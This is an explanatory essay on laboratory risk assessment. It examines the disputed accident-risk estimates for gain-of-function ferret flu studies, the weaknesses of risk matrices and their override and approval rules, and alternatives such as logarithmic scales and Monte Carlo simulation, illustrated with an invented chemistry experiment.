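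Many of Fouchier's reductions rest on weak evidence. He wrote that there is no exact figure for how well each safety measure works, and that he assumed a factor of at least 10. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called both this factor and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They estimated that vaccines and drugs together reduce infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100. They also said he counted some protections twice, because staff in many of the laboratories used to derive the 0.2% figure already had vaccines and prompt treatment.

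The lack of viral infections also means little, because with no events in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as 3 divided by 2,044, or about 0.15% a year, which is close to the original 0.2%. Most of the precautions, such as vaccinating staff, protect only people inside the laboratory, not those who receive material sent out by mistake. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless or did not know it contained a dangerous flu virus.

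Fouchier's objection to using a single average for all laboratories was stronger. His group worked with airtight cabinets that an ordinary level 3 laboratory doesn't have, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should take some account of this. He also pointed to a decade of similar transmission studies without a recorded infection. But his claim that the viruses would spread poorly among humans weakens the main justification for the ferret experiments, which was predicting pandemics. If the experiments reveal little about humans, they are also less useful for that purpose.

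*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports a third estimate, from the research firm Gryphon Scientific, which put the chance of a pandemic from an accident in this type of US research at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. This estimate covers the whole country, so the figure for one laboratory would be lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Even divided among dozens of laboratories, it would be thousands of times higher than Fouchier's.

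Both sides had an interest in the answer. Fouchier was rating his own laboratory and disclosed his funding for such research. Lipsitch and Inglesby, who had publicly backed the pause, recommended that people without a clear personal stake run the official assessment.

### The chance that the estimate is wrong

An estimate as small as Fouchier's has a more general weakness, whatever the merits of its individual steps. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", they express the full probability as:

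P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. If the argument looks very solid but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, then the probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

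One in 1,000 is probably a low estimate of how often scientific papers contain a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true share of flawed papers is probably higher, since many are never retracted. Even in hospitals, where patients' lives can depend on the right dose, staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

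Lipsitch and Inglesby's article first gave the lowest death toll as 2 million. Multiplying that by 0.01% gives 200 expected deaths, not the 2,000 they printed. Two months later, *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected the toll to 20 million. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a study of the ethics of the same experiments, still quotes the uncorrected range.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in calculation from errors in the model, which describes the particular case, and errors in the underlying theory. A chemist who overlooks a side reaction makes a model error. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made the same kind of error when they left out a reaction involving lithium-7. As a result, the yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. The explosion exposed a Japanese fishing crew to fallout, and one of them died.

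A reader might be 99% sure that Fouchier's calculation for his laboratory is sound, and think that if it isn't, the risk is 0.01% a year, the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby. That reader should put the risk at about one in a million a year, which is more than 30,000 times Fouchier's highest estimate. If the event killed 20 million people, that risk would mean 20 expected deaths a year, so even someone who almost entirely agrees with Fouchier has reason to worry.

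The result depends heavily on what the reader believes about the risk if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. In their main example, physicists calculated before an American particle collider started up that the chance of it producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. Other researchers did find a serious flaw five years after the collider began operating, but correcting it lowered the estimate to below one in a trillion per year.

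Extremely small probability estimates are suspect. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who put the chance of a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support a number that small, even if the collider is perfectly safe. An assessor would also need to estimate how likely the argument is to be wrong, and what would follow if it were.

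Ord and colleagues reserve this extra analysis for very high stakes. They write that an additional one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, but the same additional chance of a house fire does not. However, a possible error could also matter at lower stakes, as with the explosion in the worked example. Suppose the student's estimate of 1 in 20,000 rests on a heat calculation with a 1 in 100 chance of a serious mistake, and that after such a mistake the mixture would explode once in 100 runs. The overall chance is then about 1 in 6,700, which moves the explosion up one likelihood category, raises its score from 5 to 10, and ranks it above the fire.

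A second, independent argument reduces this kind of risk. If another chemist estimates the heat by a different method, also with a 1 in 100 chance of a serious mistake, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the explosion drops back to its original category. This calculation fails if both chemists take the same wrong value from the same handbook. The physicists who assessed the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider also used several arguments. They argued that any black hole would decay at once, that a stable one could probably not lose its electric charge, and that even a stable, neutral one would either grow too slowly to matter or be of a kind that would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

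### Rules that override the score

Many laboratories will not do any of these calculations. They can instead send an experiment to further review because of its worst outcome, whatever its score. The University of Illinois does this in a table for rating each step of a procedure. Reviewers rate probability as 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and severity as 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 or 49, then multiply the two. Any step that scores above 63 requires changes to lower the risk.

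| Severity | Extremely unlikely (1) | Remote (3) | Occasional (5) | Reasonably possible (7) | Frequent (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light injuries, first aid (9) | 9 | 27 | 45 | 63 | **81** |
| Heavy injuries, medical attention (16) | 16 | 48 | **80** | **112** | **144** |
| Critical, severe injuries (25) | 25 | **75** | **125** | **175** | **225** |
| Catastrophic, fatality (49) | 49 | **147** | **245** | **343** | **441** |

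The bold scores are above the threshold of 63. The steep severity scale gives deaths much more weight than a scale from 1 to 5 would, and a fatal accident rated "remote" scores 147. But one rated "extremely unlikely" scores 49, which is below the threshold, while frequent first-aid injuries score 81. The table doesn't define "extremely unlikely" with a number, so a student could keep a fatal explosion under the threshold by choosing the lowest probability.

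The university closes this gap by requiring further review of any failure that can have critical or catastrophic consequences, regardless of its overall score. The explosion and the toxic cloud each score 49, and both go to review. The student can't avoid this by arguing for a lower probability rating, which is the rating with the least evidence behind it.

How well an override works depends on the wording of its trigger. In 2017 the US health department introduced a special review for research that enhances potential pandemic pathogens. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* quotes the definition of such a pathogen as "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" in humans. Someone therefore has to judge likelihood before the rule applies, even though it appears to be about outcomes. A researcher who believes, as Fouchier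 did, that ferret-adapted viruses would spread poorly among humans could conclude that the rule doesn't cover them.

A newer US policy, dated July 2026, goes further. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, it bans federal funding for research that has a "substantial risk" of producing listed outcomes, such as a more transmissible agent, if the research could also seriously harm society. An independent body must review borderline projects. Institutions must check all their life sciences research against the criteria, not just work on listed dangerous pathogens. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such experiments, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the ban covers work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The term "substantial risk" still leaves room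 for dispute about probability.

Broad rules also catch work that poses little danger. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects US agencies paused in 2025 will stay on hold under the new policy. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy would have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said it could be too loose or too strict. Some of this harm comes from banning and pausing work, which can take years. An override rule in a chemistry department could instead require a second review, which takes hours.

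Almost any experiment "can" kill someone if the word is taken literally, since a student could slip while carrying a glass bottle. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk decisions, calls a related worry ["Pascal's mugging"](): if tiny probabilities matter, a large enough imagined disaster could rule out almost anything.

Ord and colleagues discuss the same objection using the example of dropping a pencil. They answer that nobody can describe how dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. A laboratory can use this test and apply its override only when someone can describe each step from the experiment to the disaster.

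Even with that test, the benefit of a review varies enormously among hazards that could kill. Suppose a review takes five hours and halves the probability of the accident over a year of 100 runs.

| Worst outcome | Likelihood per run | Expected deaths per year without review | Review hours per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death, very remote | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.00001 | 1,000,000 |
| Explosion (C) | 1 in 20,000 | 0.005 | 2,000 |
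| Toxic cloud (D) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 |

Two thousand hours is about one person's working year, which most people would consider well worth spending to save a life. A million hours is about 500 working years, and the same staff could almost certainly save more lives by inspecting fume hoods. The override for fatal outcomes treats all three hazards alike, and the reviewer who applies it doesn't know the probabilities in the table.

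The reviewer usually knows how far the harm could reach. A laboratory could therefore have the safety officer briefly check every potentially fatal experiment, and reserve the full review, with a second independent estimate, for accidents that could kill people outside the room. The explosion would get the short check, and the toxic cloud would get the full review. Nobody seems to have tested such a two-step rule, and it would still depend on someone noticing nearby hazards, such as the gas tank next door.

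## Deciding from the rating whether the experiment goes ahead

In many laboratories, the rating determines which precautions the student must add and whether the work can start. Pickering and Cowley note that a matrix therefore needs one risk level for each response the organisation wants to distinguish. Three levels are enough if the responses are to stop, go ahead, or go ahead with set precautions.

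### What each level triggers

The University of Reading's *Project/Activity Risk Assessment Form (RA2)* has four risk levels. A "broadly acceptable" risk needs no further action. If the risk is "tolerable", the task may proceed, but staff should still reduce the risk where reasonably practicable. A "serious" risk requires more precautions, and a task with an "intolerable" risk can't go ahead as it stands. The University of Nottingham multiplies two ratings from 1 to 5 and doesn't allow work to proceed "without further consideration" if a hazard is still rated high after precautions. That wording doesn't specify who has to consider it or what would satisfy them.

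Who approves the work often depends on something other than the rating. At the University of Hong Kong, the head of department can approve research whose risks resemble those the department already manages under its codes of practice. If the codes don't cover a hazard, the researcher must write a more detailed assessment, which the head reviews and may pass to the Director of Safety. Under Loughborough University's *Biological Safety Policy*, biosafety supervisors approve assessments for agents in hazard groups 1 and 2, the two mildest of Britain's four. Work with genetically modified organisms goes to a committee before it starts.

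In the worked example, the earlier colour bands (green up to 5, yellow from 6 to 12, red from 15) would give the solvent fire more attention than the explosion. Hong Kong's rule would probably reverse that order, because most chemistry departments have a code for flammable solvents and none would have one for a new reactive mixture. It is also much easier to check whether a code covers a hazard than whether an explosion happens once in 20,000 runs. The rule has a gap, though, because a familiar hazard can still be large.

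Some institutions leave much of the checking to the person who did the rating. Georgia Tech's *Biological Risk Assessment Form* (2022) requires the principal investigator, who leads the research group, to make the assessment and review it every year or when a new project begins. WHO's *Risk Assessment Templates* (2020) include a line for a named approver and a yes-or-no question about whether work should proceed. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a laboratory can add precautions, stop, narrow the work, or find another laboratory that already has the right precautions.

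### Rating the risk again after precautions

The decision usually rests on the second rating, so assessors need to know which precautions the first one already included. WHO's monograph leaves all control measures out of the initial risk, while its template counts existing measures and leaves out only the additional ones. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but mixing them counts a precaution twice. If the student's estimate of 1 fire in 500 runs already assumes a fume hood, listing the hood as a precaution and lowering the likelihood again makes the fire look rarer than it is.

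The second rating often assumes precautions that aren't in place yet. UC Riverside has reviewers list existing precautions together with ones that "need to be in place". Suppose the student plans to add a flame-resistant coat and a cut-off that switches off the heater if the mixture gets too hot. In the invented laboratory, the supervisor can approve a green hazard alone, but a yellow one also needs the safety officer's approval.

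| Precautions counted for the fire | Likelihood per run | Severity | Score | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the existing ones | 3 (1 in 500) | 3 | 9 | Yellow |
| Cut-off that prevents nine fires in ten | 2 (1 in 5,000) | 3 | 6 | Yellow |
| Cut-off, plus a coat that limits burns to ones a doctor can treat | 2 (1 in 5,000) | 2 | 4 | Green |
| The same, but someone wired the cut-off wrongly | 3 (1 in 500) | 2 | 6 | Yellow |

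The green rating, and therefore the decision to leave out the safety officer, depends on a cut-off that nobody has tested. The student could test it with an oil bath instead of the reactive mixture, and 29 successful trials in a row would show with 95% confidence that it fails less than one time in ten. The trials wouldn't cover fires that start some other way, such as a spill on the hotplate.

Two precautions can also fail together. If the student adds an alarm that, like the cut-off, prevents nine fires in ten, the two together should prevent 99 in 100. A fire would then happen once in 50,000 runs, which puts it in the lowest likelihood band. But if both devices use the same thermometer, and faults in that thermometer cause half of each device's failures, they prevent only about 95 fires in 100. A fire then happens once in 9,500 runs, which is one band higher.

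Other precautions work only if a person notices that something is wrong. The first-aid kit in UMBC's hydrofluoric acid example contains calcium gluconate, the standard treatment, but it does little for someone who feels no pain at first and doesn't realise they need it.

A precaution can reduce risk and still fail the rule that the final level should be lower than the initial one. The explosion is already in the lowest likelihood band, so a precaution that makes it a hundred times rarer leaves the score at 5. UMBC's matrix has the same limit, since a hazard with low likelihood and high severity is "medium" however rare it becomes. A student there could follow the rule dishonestly by overstating the initial likelihood or pretending that the precaution makes the death less severe.

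### How a reviewer can notice

*Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, a report for Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, contrasts good practice with common mistakes in 26 case studies. *Incident Report*, from JOIFF, an organisation for industrial emergency services, lists some of those mistakes, including doing an assessment to justify a decision already made and failing to link hazards to precautions.

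A missing link between a hazard and its precautions is the easier of the two to spot. Many forms have five precautions in one box and a lower letter in the next, without showing which precaution lowered which rating. The reviewer can have the student write down these links, then cross out one precaution at a time and see whether the level changes. If it does, as with the cut-off, the student should have to show that the precaution works. The University of Waterloo's *Laboratory Project Hazard and Risk Assessment Form* takes a similar approach to likelihood, with a question about whether the researcher has searched the literature for similar processes and a warning that the Safety Office will ask.

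Hazards moved just across a category boundary are harder to catch on a single form. A likelihood of "2" could mean 1 in 9,000 or 1 in 1,001, so the reviewer needs the estimate as well as the category. A safety officer who keeps all the department's forms can also look for a pattern, such as many final scores of 4 or 5 and hardly any of 6. This wouldn't prove cheating, because honest students who add precautions only until the score is low enough would produce the same pattern. It would show the officer which forms to read closely.

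### What colour does to the choice

People may also want to move a risk across a boundary when they have nothing to gain from a better score. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu about their research, describes a bias towards precautions that move a risk from one colour to another. The evidence comes from two randomised studies. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people often decide from the gist of information rather than its exact details. A colour is a very simple gist, so the researchers expected people to value a reduction in risk more if it changed the colour.

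They measured this through participants' choices between options and their willingness to pay. They tested both the usual colour format, with a single colour in each cell, and one that split some cells between colours. The results supported the prediction, though the researchers call the evidence preliminary. The bias appeared only among more numerate people, or was stronger among them.

Such a bias could favour a much less effective precaution. In the worked example, the cut-off takes the fire from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, which lowers the expected harm by 0.18 per run but leaves the fire yellow. A chemical splash that sends someone to a doctor once in 900 runs would score 3 × 2 = 6, also yellow. Better goggles that reduce this to once in 1,100 runs would bring the score down to 4, which is green, but lower the expected harm by only 0.002 per run. Someone drawn to the change of colour would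 buy the goggles, although the cut-off reduces expected harm by about 90 times as much.

Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them. They point out that highly numerate people are the most likely to use risk matrices, and that describes a chemistry department. The advice is easy to follow, so it is worth taking even on preliminary evidence. But removing the colours from the invented laboratory's matrix would leave the approval rule in place. A student who lowered the rating from 6 to 4 would still avoid a trip to the safety officer, which is a rational reason to prefer the goggles.

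### Twenty low hazards

A reviewer who has rated every hazard still has to decide whether the whole experiment goes ahead. WHO's template has a box for the overall risk, with instructions to consider the individual ratings "separately or collectively as appropriate", but no rule for combining them. No rule could work from the ratings alone, because "low" doesn't stand for a fixed amount of risk, and twenty "low" ratings therefore have no fixed total.

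If an experiment's overall rating is simply its highest single rating, two experiments can both be green even though one has a thousand times the expected harm of the other. For example, two experiments might each have twenty green hazards. In the first, every hazard is a small cut that happens once in 2,000 runs. Each has an expected harm of 0.0005 per run, so the total is 0.01. In the second, every hazard is a different way for the student to die, each as rare as the explosion. Each has an expected harm of 0.5 per run, so the total is 10, as high as some risks in the laboratory's red cells. The student would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in each run.

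Adding the scores doesn't help either. Twenty cuts at 2 points each total 40, more than the 25 for a near-certain death. Treating the twenty fatal hazards as one is better, but the result then depends on where the likelihood bands begin and end. Together they have a likelihood just under 1 in 1,000 and score 10, which is yellow. Adding one more moves the combined likelihood up a band and raises the score to 15, which makes the experiment red.

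If each step is rated separately, a student can make an experiment look safer by dividing it into enough steps, and a department can do the same without meaning to. JOIFF's list of mistakes includes considering the risk from only one activity. A safety officer can approve 200 green-rated experiments a year without ever considering their total risk. The total is easier to estimate for one severity level at a time, because small probabilities of the same harm can be added. For example, adding up rough probabilities for all the ways an experiment could kill someone doesn't require judging how many cuts equal a death.

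### Spending on precautions

Departments also use ratings to decide which hazards to spend money on first. Cox argued in 2008 that no one can allocate money effectively using a matrix's categories. The rating describes the size of a risk, but a department also needs to know how much of that risk a precaution would remove and what the precaution would cost.

In the following example, the department has £1,000 for the student's experiment. The blast shield comes in a weak version and a strong version at the same price. The prices and effects are invented.

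| Hazard and precaution | Score | Expected harm per run | Cost | Expected harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire: cut-off | 9 | 0.2 | £600 | 0.18 |
| Explosion: weak shield | 5 | 0.5 | £1,000 | 0.10 |
| Explosion: strong shield | 5 | 0.5 | £1,000 | 0.35 |
| Cut: thick gloves | 4 | 0.05 | £100 | 0.04 |

If the supplier only has the weak shield, the best purchase is the cut-off and the gloves, which together remove 0.22 for £700. A buyer who started with the largest risk would spend everything on the shield and remove only 0.10. A buyer who followed the matrix's order, with the fire first, would happen to make the right purchase, even though the matrix ranks the fire and the explosion wrongly. If the strong shield is available, the best purchase is the shield alone. The scores are the same in both cases, so a buyer couldn't tell from them which purchase to make.

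In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) simulated organisations that used simple formulas, such as probability multiplied by impact, to choose precautions against many hazards. Even under conditions that favoured them, the formulas achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction that the best choices did for the same money. A matrix would probably do worse, because it starts from categories instead of probabilities.

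Ranking precautions by the risk they remove per pound achieved 98% to 100% of the possible reduction, except with the smallest budgets. For example, the gloves remove the most harm per pound, so a buyer who follows this ranking gets them first and then has only £900 left, too little for the strong shield. With £1,100, the same ranking leads to the gloves and the shield, which is the best choice.

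Cox assumed that precautions don't affect one another, but real ones do. A blast shield also protects the student from burning solvent, for example, and a precaution that helps with several hazards is worth more than its effect on any one of them. The calculation also needs an estimate of each precaution's effect, which a laboratory without accident data often lacks. Still, the student could probably say that the gloves are cheap and would stop most cuts.

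Defenders of the matrix largely accept this criticism. In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017) replies that the risk manager, not the matrix, is responsible for choosing precautions. In his example, a leaking pipe in a staff kitchen is a low risk, but calling a plumber costs so little that the organisation should do it anyway. This reply holds only where someone makes that separate judgement. If a form has a column for the risk level but none for the cost or effect of a precaution, many users will address the highest-rated risks first.

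### Whether a matrix improves decisions

Cox wrote in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve risk management decisions. Pickering and Cowley came to the same conclusion in 2010, and in 2021 Sutherland and colleagues still described the empirical work on matrices and decision making as scarce. The 2021 experiments tested how well people read a matrix, and the studies of colour tested which risk reductions people prefer. There seems to be no study that compares accident numbers in laboratories with and without a matrix, or that checks which group stopped the more dangerous experiments.

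Serious accidents may be too rare to easily compare departments that use a risk matrix with those that don't. If a department has one every ten years and a matrix halves the rate, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 470 years of departmental records in each group, such as 94 departments followed for five years. An easier test would use descriptions of past experiments, some of which ended in an accident. Researchers could randomly give reviewers a matrix, a list of questions or a blank page, and see how many of the dangerous experiments each group would have stopped.

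Without such evidence, defenders instead cite the discussion a matrix prompts. Talbot writes that this discussion is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating", and that a matrix helps keep a workshop on topic. He describes the matrix as a way to support decisions, not make them, and thinks that most of its faults appear only when people use it on its own, which he says they rarely do. WHO similarly holds that, in risk assessment generally, considering all the relevant information carefully matters more than the steps and their order.

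In Talbot's hypothetical kitchen example, the assessors first rate a slip on the wet floor as unlikely, then raise the rating after finding in the incident reports that it has happened more than seven times in ten years. The useful step was looking up the reports, which a checklist could also prompt. Talbot says this kind of discussion among assessors is valuable even without data, but he offers no data on its benefits.

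The research on raters addresses only part of his case. He expects independent teams to reach similar rankings once the risks and scales are well defined, but Carvalho and Melo's analysts disagreed widely despite detailed definitions, and Ball and Watt's assessors disagreed widely even after long reflection. Neither result rules out a benefit from discussion, because people who never agree on a number can still notice that the cut-off needs testing. The experiments on matrices and text don't rule it out either, because their participants answered questions online and did not rate anything together.

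Choosing between a 2 and a 3 can also take time away from discussing the cut-off. Nicholls and Carroll's teams could argue at length over frequencies. A department could check its own files for this problem by counting how many reviews in the past year led someone to change the experiment, for example by using a smaller batch or a milder solvent, and how many changed only the rating.

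## Repairing the matrix or replacing it

Critics and defenders of the risk matrix agree about many of its faults but disagree about what laboratories should do about them. Some would replace the matrix with estimates of the probability and amount of harm. Others would rebuild its scales, or keep it as an easy way to start a discussion.

### Three positions

Krisper argues for replacing the matrix with numerical estimates. Someone who thinks a solvent fire happens between once in 100 and once in 2,500 runs can write that range down, whereas with a matrix they have to pick one band and lose the rest of the range. With numbers, they can also multiply probabilities by amounts of harm and carry the uncertainty in each through to the result. Krisper's group in Graz is developing a quantitative tool, so he isn't neutral, but his argument doesn't depend on the tool.

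According to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), Thomas and colleagues think that anyone who recommends a method with such obvious inconsistencies should have to show that it does no damage. Hubbard (2024), who writes books on measuring uncertain quantities, adds that the most popular "structured" methods make people more confident while making their judgements worse. If he is right, a department's satisfaction with its matrix is no evidence that the matrix works. Anyone who recommends simulation to a chemistry department has the same burden of proof, though, because nobody seems to have shown that simulation prevents laboratory accidents either.

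Levine, Paul Baybutt of the process safety company Primatech, and the Danish risk researcher Nijs Jan Duijm have all proposed keeping the matrix but changing its scales so that the ratings follow the size of the risk.

Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, defends the matrix as good value for simple or urgent jobs such as lifting boxes, and complains that critics rarely suggest an alternative for such jobs. He thinks multiplying the two ratings sets a matrix up to fail, and that organisations can easily stop doing it. He also notes that many successful organisations use matrices, but this is weak support because many unsuccessful ones do too. Talbot promotes risk assessment software, so he too has an interest. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* makes the more modest claim that the matrix quickly directs senior managers to the most significant risks.

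Jonathan Klane, who has directed safety for hundreds of research laboratories, takes a similar view. In *Beyond the Risk Matrix*, Bauder reports Klane's advice to use the grid for comparing risks and presenting them to a group, but not to trust a single score. Klane recommends combining it with other techniques, such as asking "what if?" about each step. He calls the combination "synergistic", but the article includes no test of that claim.

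### Adding the ratings

The cheapest repair costs the laboratory nothing. On scales with tenfold steps, the student can add the two ratings instead of multiplying them:

| Hazard | Expected harm per run | Ratings multiplied | Ratings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut (A) | 0.05 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Fire (B) | 0.2 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Explosion (C) | 0.5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

The fire no longer outranks the explosion, although the matrix still can't show that the explosion is the larger risk. Each extra point now also stands for about ten times as much expected harm. A score of 5 covers expected harm of 0.01 to 0.1 per run, and a 6 covers 0.1 to 1.

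Krisper's example of two leaking vehicles changes in the same way. A car leaks half a litre of oil a week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On his four-point scales the car scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the plane 4 × 1 = 4, even though the plane leaks far more. Adding gives both of them 5. (Krisper puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, but half a litre a week is 26, so the plane actually leaks nearly eight times as much.)

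Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, claims only that logarithmic axes relieve some limitations of linear ones, mainly by separating hazards that differ enormously in size. The open-ended bottom band can still cause reversals. For example, a fatal accident that happens once in 10 million runs has a total score of 6, one point more than the cut, but only a fiftieth of the cut's expected harm.

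### Cells that say how much safer the work must be

A student with a score of 6 still doesn't know what to do. In *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices*, Baybutt (2015) marks each cell either as tolerable or with the number of tenfold reductions the risk needs, so a 3 means that the accident has to become a thousand times less likely. His example for the risk to one person has four severity levels (first aid, lost working time, hospital and death) and five likelihood levels, the highest ending at one event every two years.

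If the student does 100 runs a year, the fire happens about once in five years, and Baybutt's matrix requires a thousandfold reduction. The explosion happens about once in 200 years and needs a hundredfold reduction. The cut happens five times a year, which is off the matrix's scale. A required reduction is more useful than a colour because the student can compare it with what a safeguard provides. A cut-off that prevents nine fires in ten provides only one of the three tenfold reductions needed, so the student should probably look for a solvent that doesn't burn.

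But the fire again ranks above the explosion, this time for a different reason. Baybutt's example puts death one step above a hospital stay, while the laboratory's scale puts it two steps above. If a death is only ten times as bad as a hospital stay, the fire really is the larger risk. A laboratory that uses another organisation's matrix therefore also adopts that organisation's judgement of how bad a death is.

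The cells have to match a risk limit that the organisation has set. Primatech's *Designing Risk Matrices* recommends dividing the total risk that a site will tolerate by the number of possible accidents. If a student's yearly risk of death at work must stay below 1 in 10,000 and there are 20 possible fatal accidents, the limit for each is 1 in 200,000. This keeps twenty "low" hazards from adding up to a large one, but it takes work, because each site needs its own matrix and a research department's list of possible accidents changes every month.

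Primatech also advises that the most severe harm should require no further action in the rarest likelihood category, because otherwise no added safeguard could make such a risk tolerable. That is reasonable in Baybutt's matrix for risks to groups of people, where the rarest category is 1 in 100 million a year. In the student's matrix, the same cell starts at 1 in 10,000 per run and contains the explosion, so the advice would be dangerous there.

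### Ranges on a continuous scale

Goerlandt and Reniers (2016) report in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* that Duijm recommends plotting hazards on continuous logarithmic axes instead of in categories. Each hazard becomes a box whose sides show how uncertain its likelihood and severity are. On these axes, hazards with the same expected harm lie on a straight diagonal line, so a reader can see which of two points has the greater expected harm.

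Goerlandt and Reniers like the simplicity of the boxes but complain that Duijm doesn't make clear what the edges mean. In the table below, the edges mark a 90% range, so the student thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. The ranges are invented.

| Hazard | Likelihood per run | Harm if it happens | Expected harm at the centre | Expected harm, lowest to highest corner |
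|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut (A) | 1 in 40 to 1 in 10 | 0.2 to 5 | 0.05 | 0.005 to 0.5 |
| Fire (B) | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 100 | 20 to 500 | 0.2 | 0.008 to 5 |
| Explosion (C) | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 to 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 25 |

The centres are now in the right order, with the explosion highest, but the boxes cross many of the same diagonals, so the order isn't certain. If the student's ranges are sound, there is about a 70% chance that the explosion has the larger expected harm and a 30% chance that the fire does, which no version of the matrix could show. The diagram also shows that more information would help most with the explosion's likelihood, which spans a factor of 100, while the fire's spans only 25.

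### Simulating a year of runs

The diagram compares the hazards but doesn't combine them. To combine them, Krisper and Hubbard recommend a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer simulates the same period many times using random numbers. The inputs are the ranges the student has already written down. Cydea's *Maths explained*, a blog post from a risk consultancy, points out that a 90% range is enough to define a distribution, and that it can come from the same person who would otherwise have picked the category. Here the distribution is lognormal, which means that a value three times too high is as probable as one three times too low.

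For the student's experiment, the program would do this:

1. Pick a likelihood per run for each hazard from its range. For the explosion it might pick 1 in 8,000.
2. Go through 100 runs, using a random number each time to decide whether each accident happens.
3. For every accident that happens, pick an amount of harm from that hazard's range.
4. Add up the harm for the year and store the total.
5. Repeat the first four steps 100,000 times, then count how many years went above each level of harm.

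Plotted as a line, the counts form a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of exceeding each level. With the ranges above, the results should settle near these values:

| Total harm in a year is above | Equivalent to | Chance | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One serious injury | 1 in 6 | Fire |
| 1,000 | One permanent disability | 1 in 60 | Explosion |
| 10,000 | One death | 1 in 150 | Explosion |
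| 50,000 | Five deaths | 1 in 1,500 | Explosion |

A simulation with too few repetitions can miss rare, severe harm. Zscaler's *Quantifying Loss With Monte Carlo Simulation*, which describes a commercial tool for estimating losses from computer break-ins, uses 1,000 repetitions. In 1,000 simulated years, the student would expect fewer than one with harm above 50,000, and could easily conclude that such harm never happens.

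The simulated chance of an explosion in a year is about 1 in 80, although the middle estimate of 1 in 20,000 per run works out to 1 in 200. The simulated chance is higher because the range is wide, and a true likelihood ten times above the middle estimate would add far more accidents than one ten times below it would remove. Unlike the matrix, the simulation therefore gives a poorly understood rare accident a higher average risk than a well-understood one with the same middle estimate.

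Next the laboratory has to decide how much risk it will accept. Mullins's *Inherent and Residual Risk Simulation* describes a model by Hubbard and Richard Seiersen that compares three curves: the risk without precautions, the risk with them, and the risk the organisation will tolerate. Krisper concedes that the tolerated curve is as arbitrary as the colours on a matrix, but it at least uses real quantities that people can argue about.

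Suppose the laboratory tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of harm worse than one death. The experiment exceeds that limit because its chance is 1 in 150. If the student uses a smaller batch that makes the explosion ten times rarer, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,500 and the experiment meets the limit. On the original matrix, the score would stay at 5.

### What the numbers don't repair

The simulation depends on the student's ranges. If the range for the explosion is ten times too low, the true chance of harm worse than one death is more than 1 in 25 a year, but the curve drawn from the wrong range looks just as smooth.

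It also includes only the hazards on the list. The toxic cloud, hazard D, won't appear in the curve unless someone has noticed the gas tank next door. Krisper accepts that missing factors are hard to detect with any method. *Reducing unknown risk*, a study of industrial safety, suggests that accident scenarios missing from companies' lists are a significant reason why efforts to prevent major accidents in the Netherlands and Belgium have stalled. This hypothesis is plausible because companies don't install precautions against accidents they haven't thought of.

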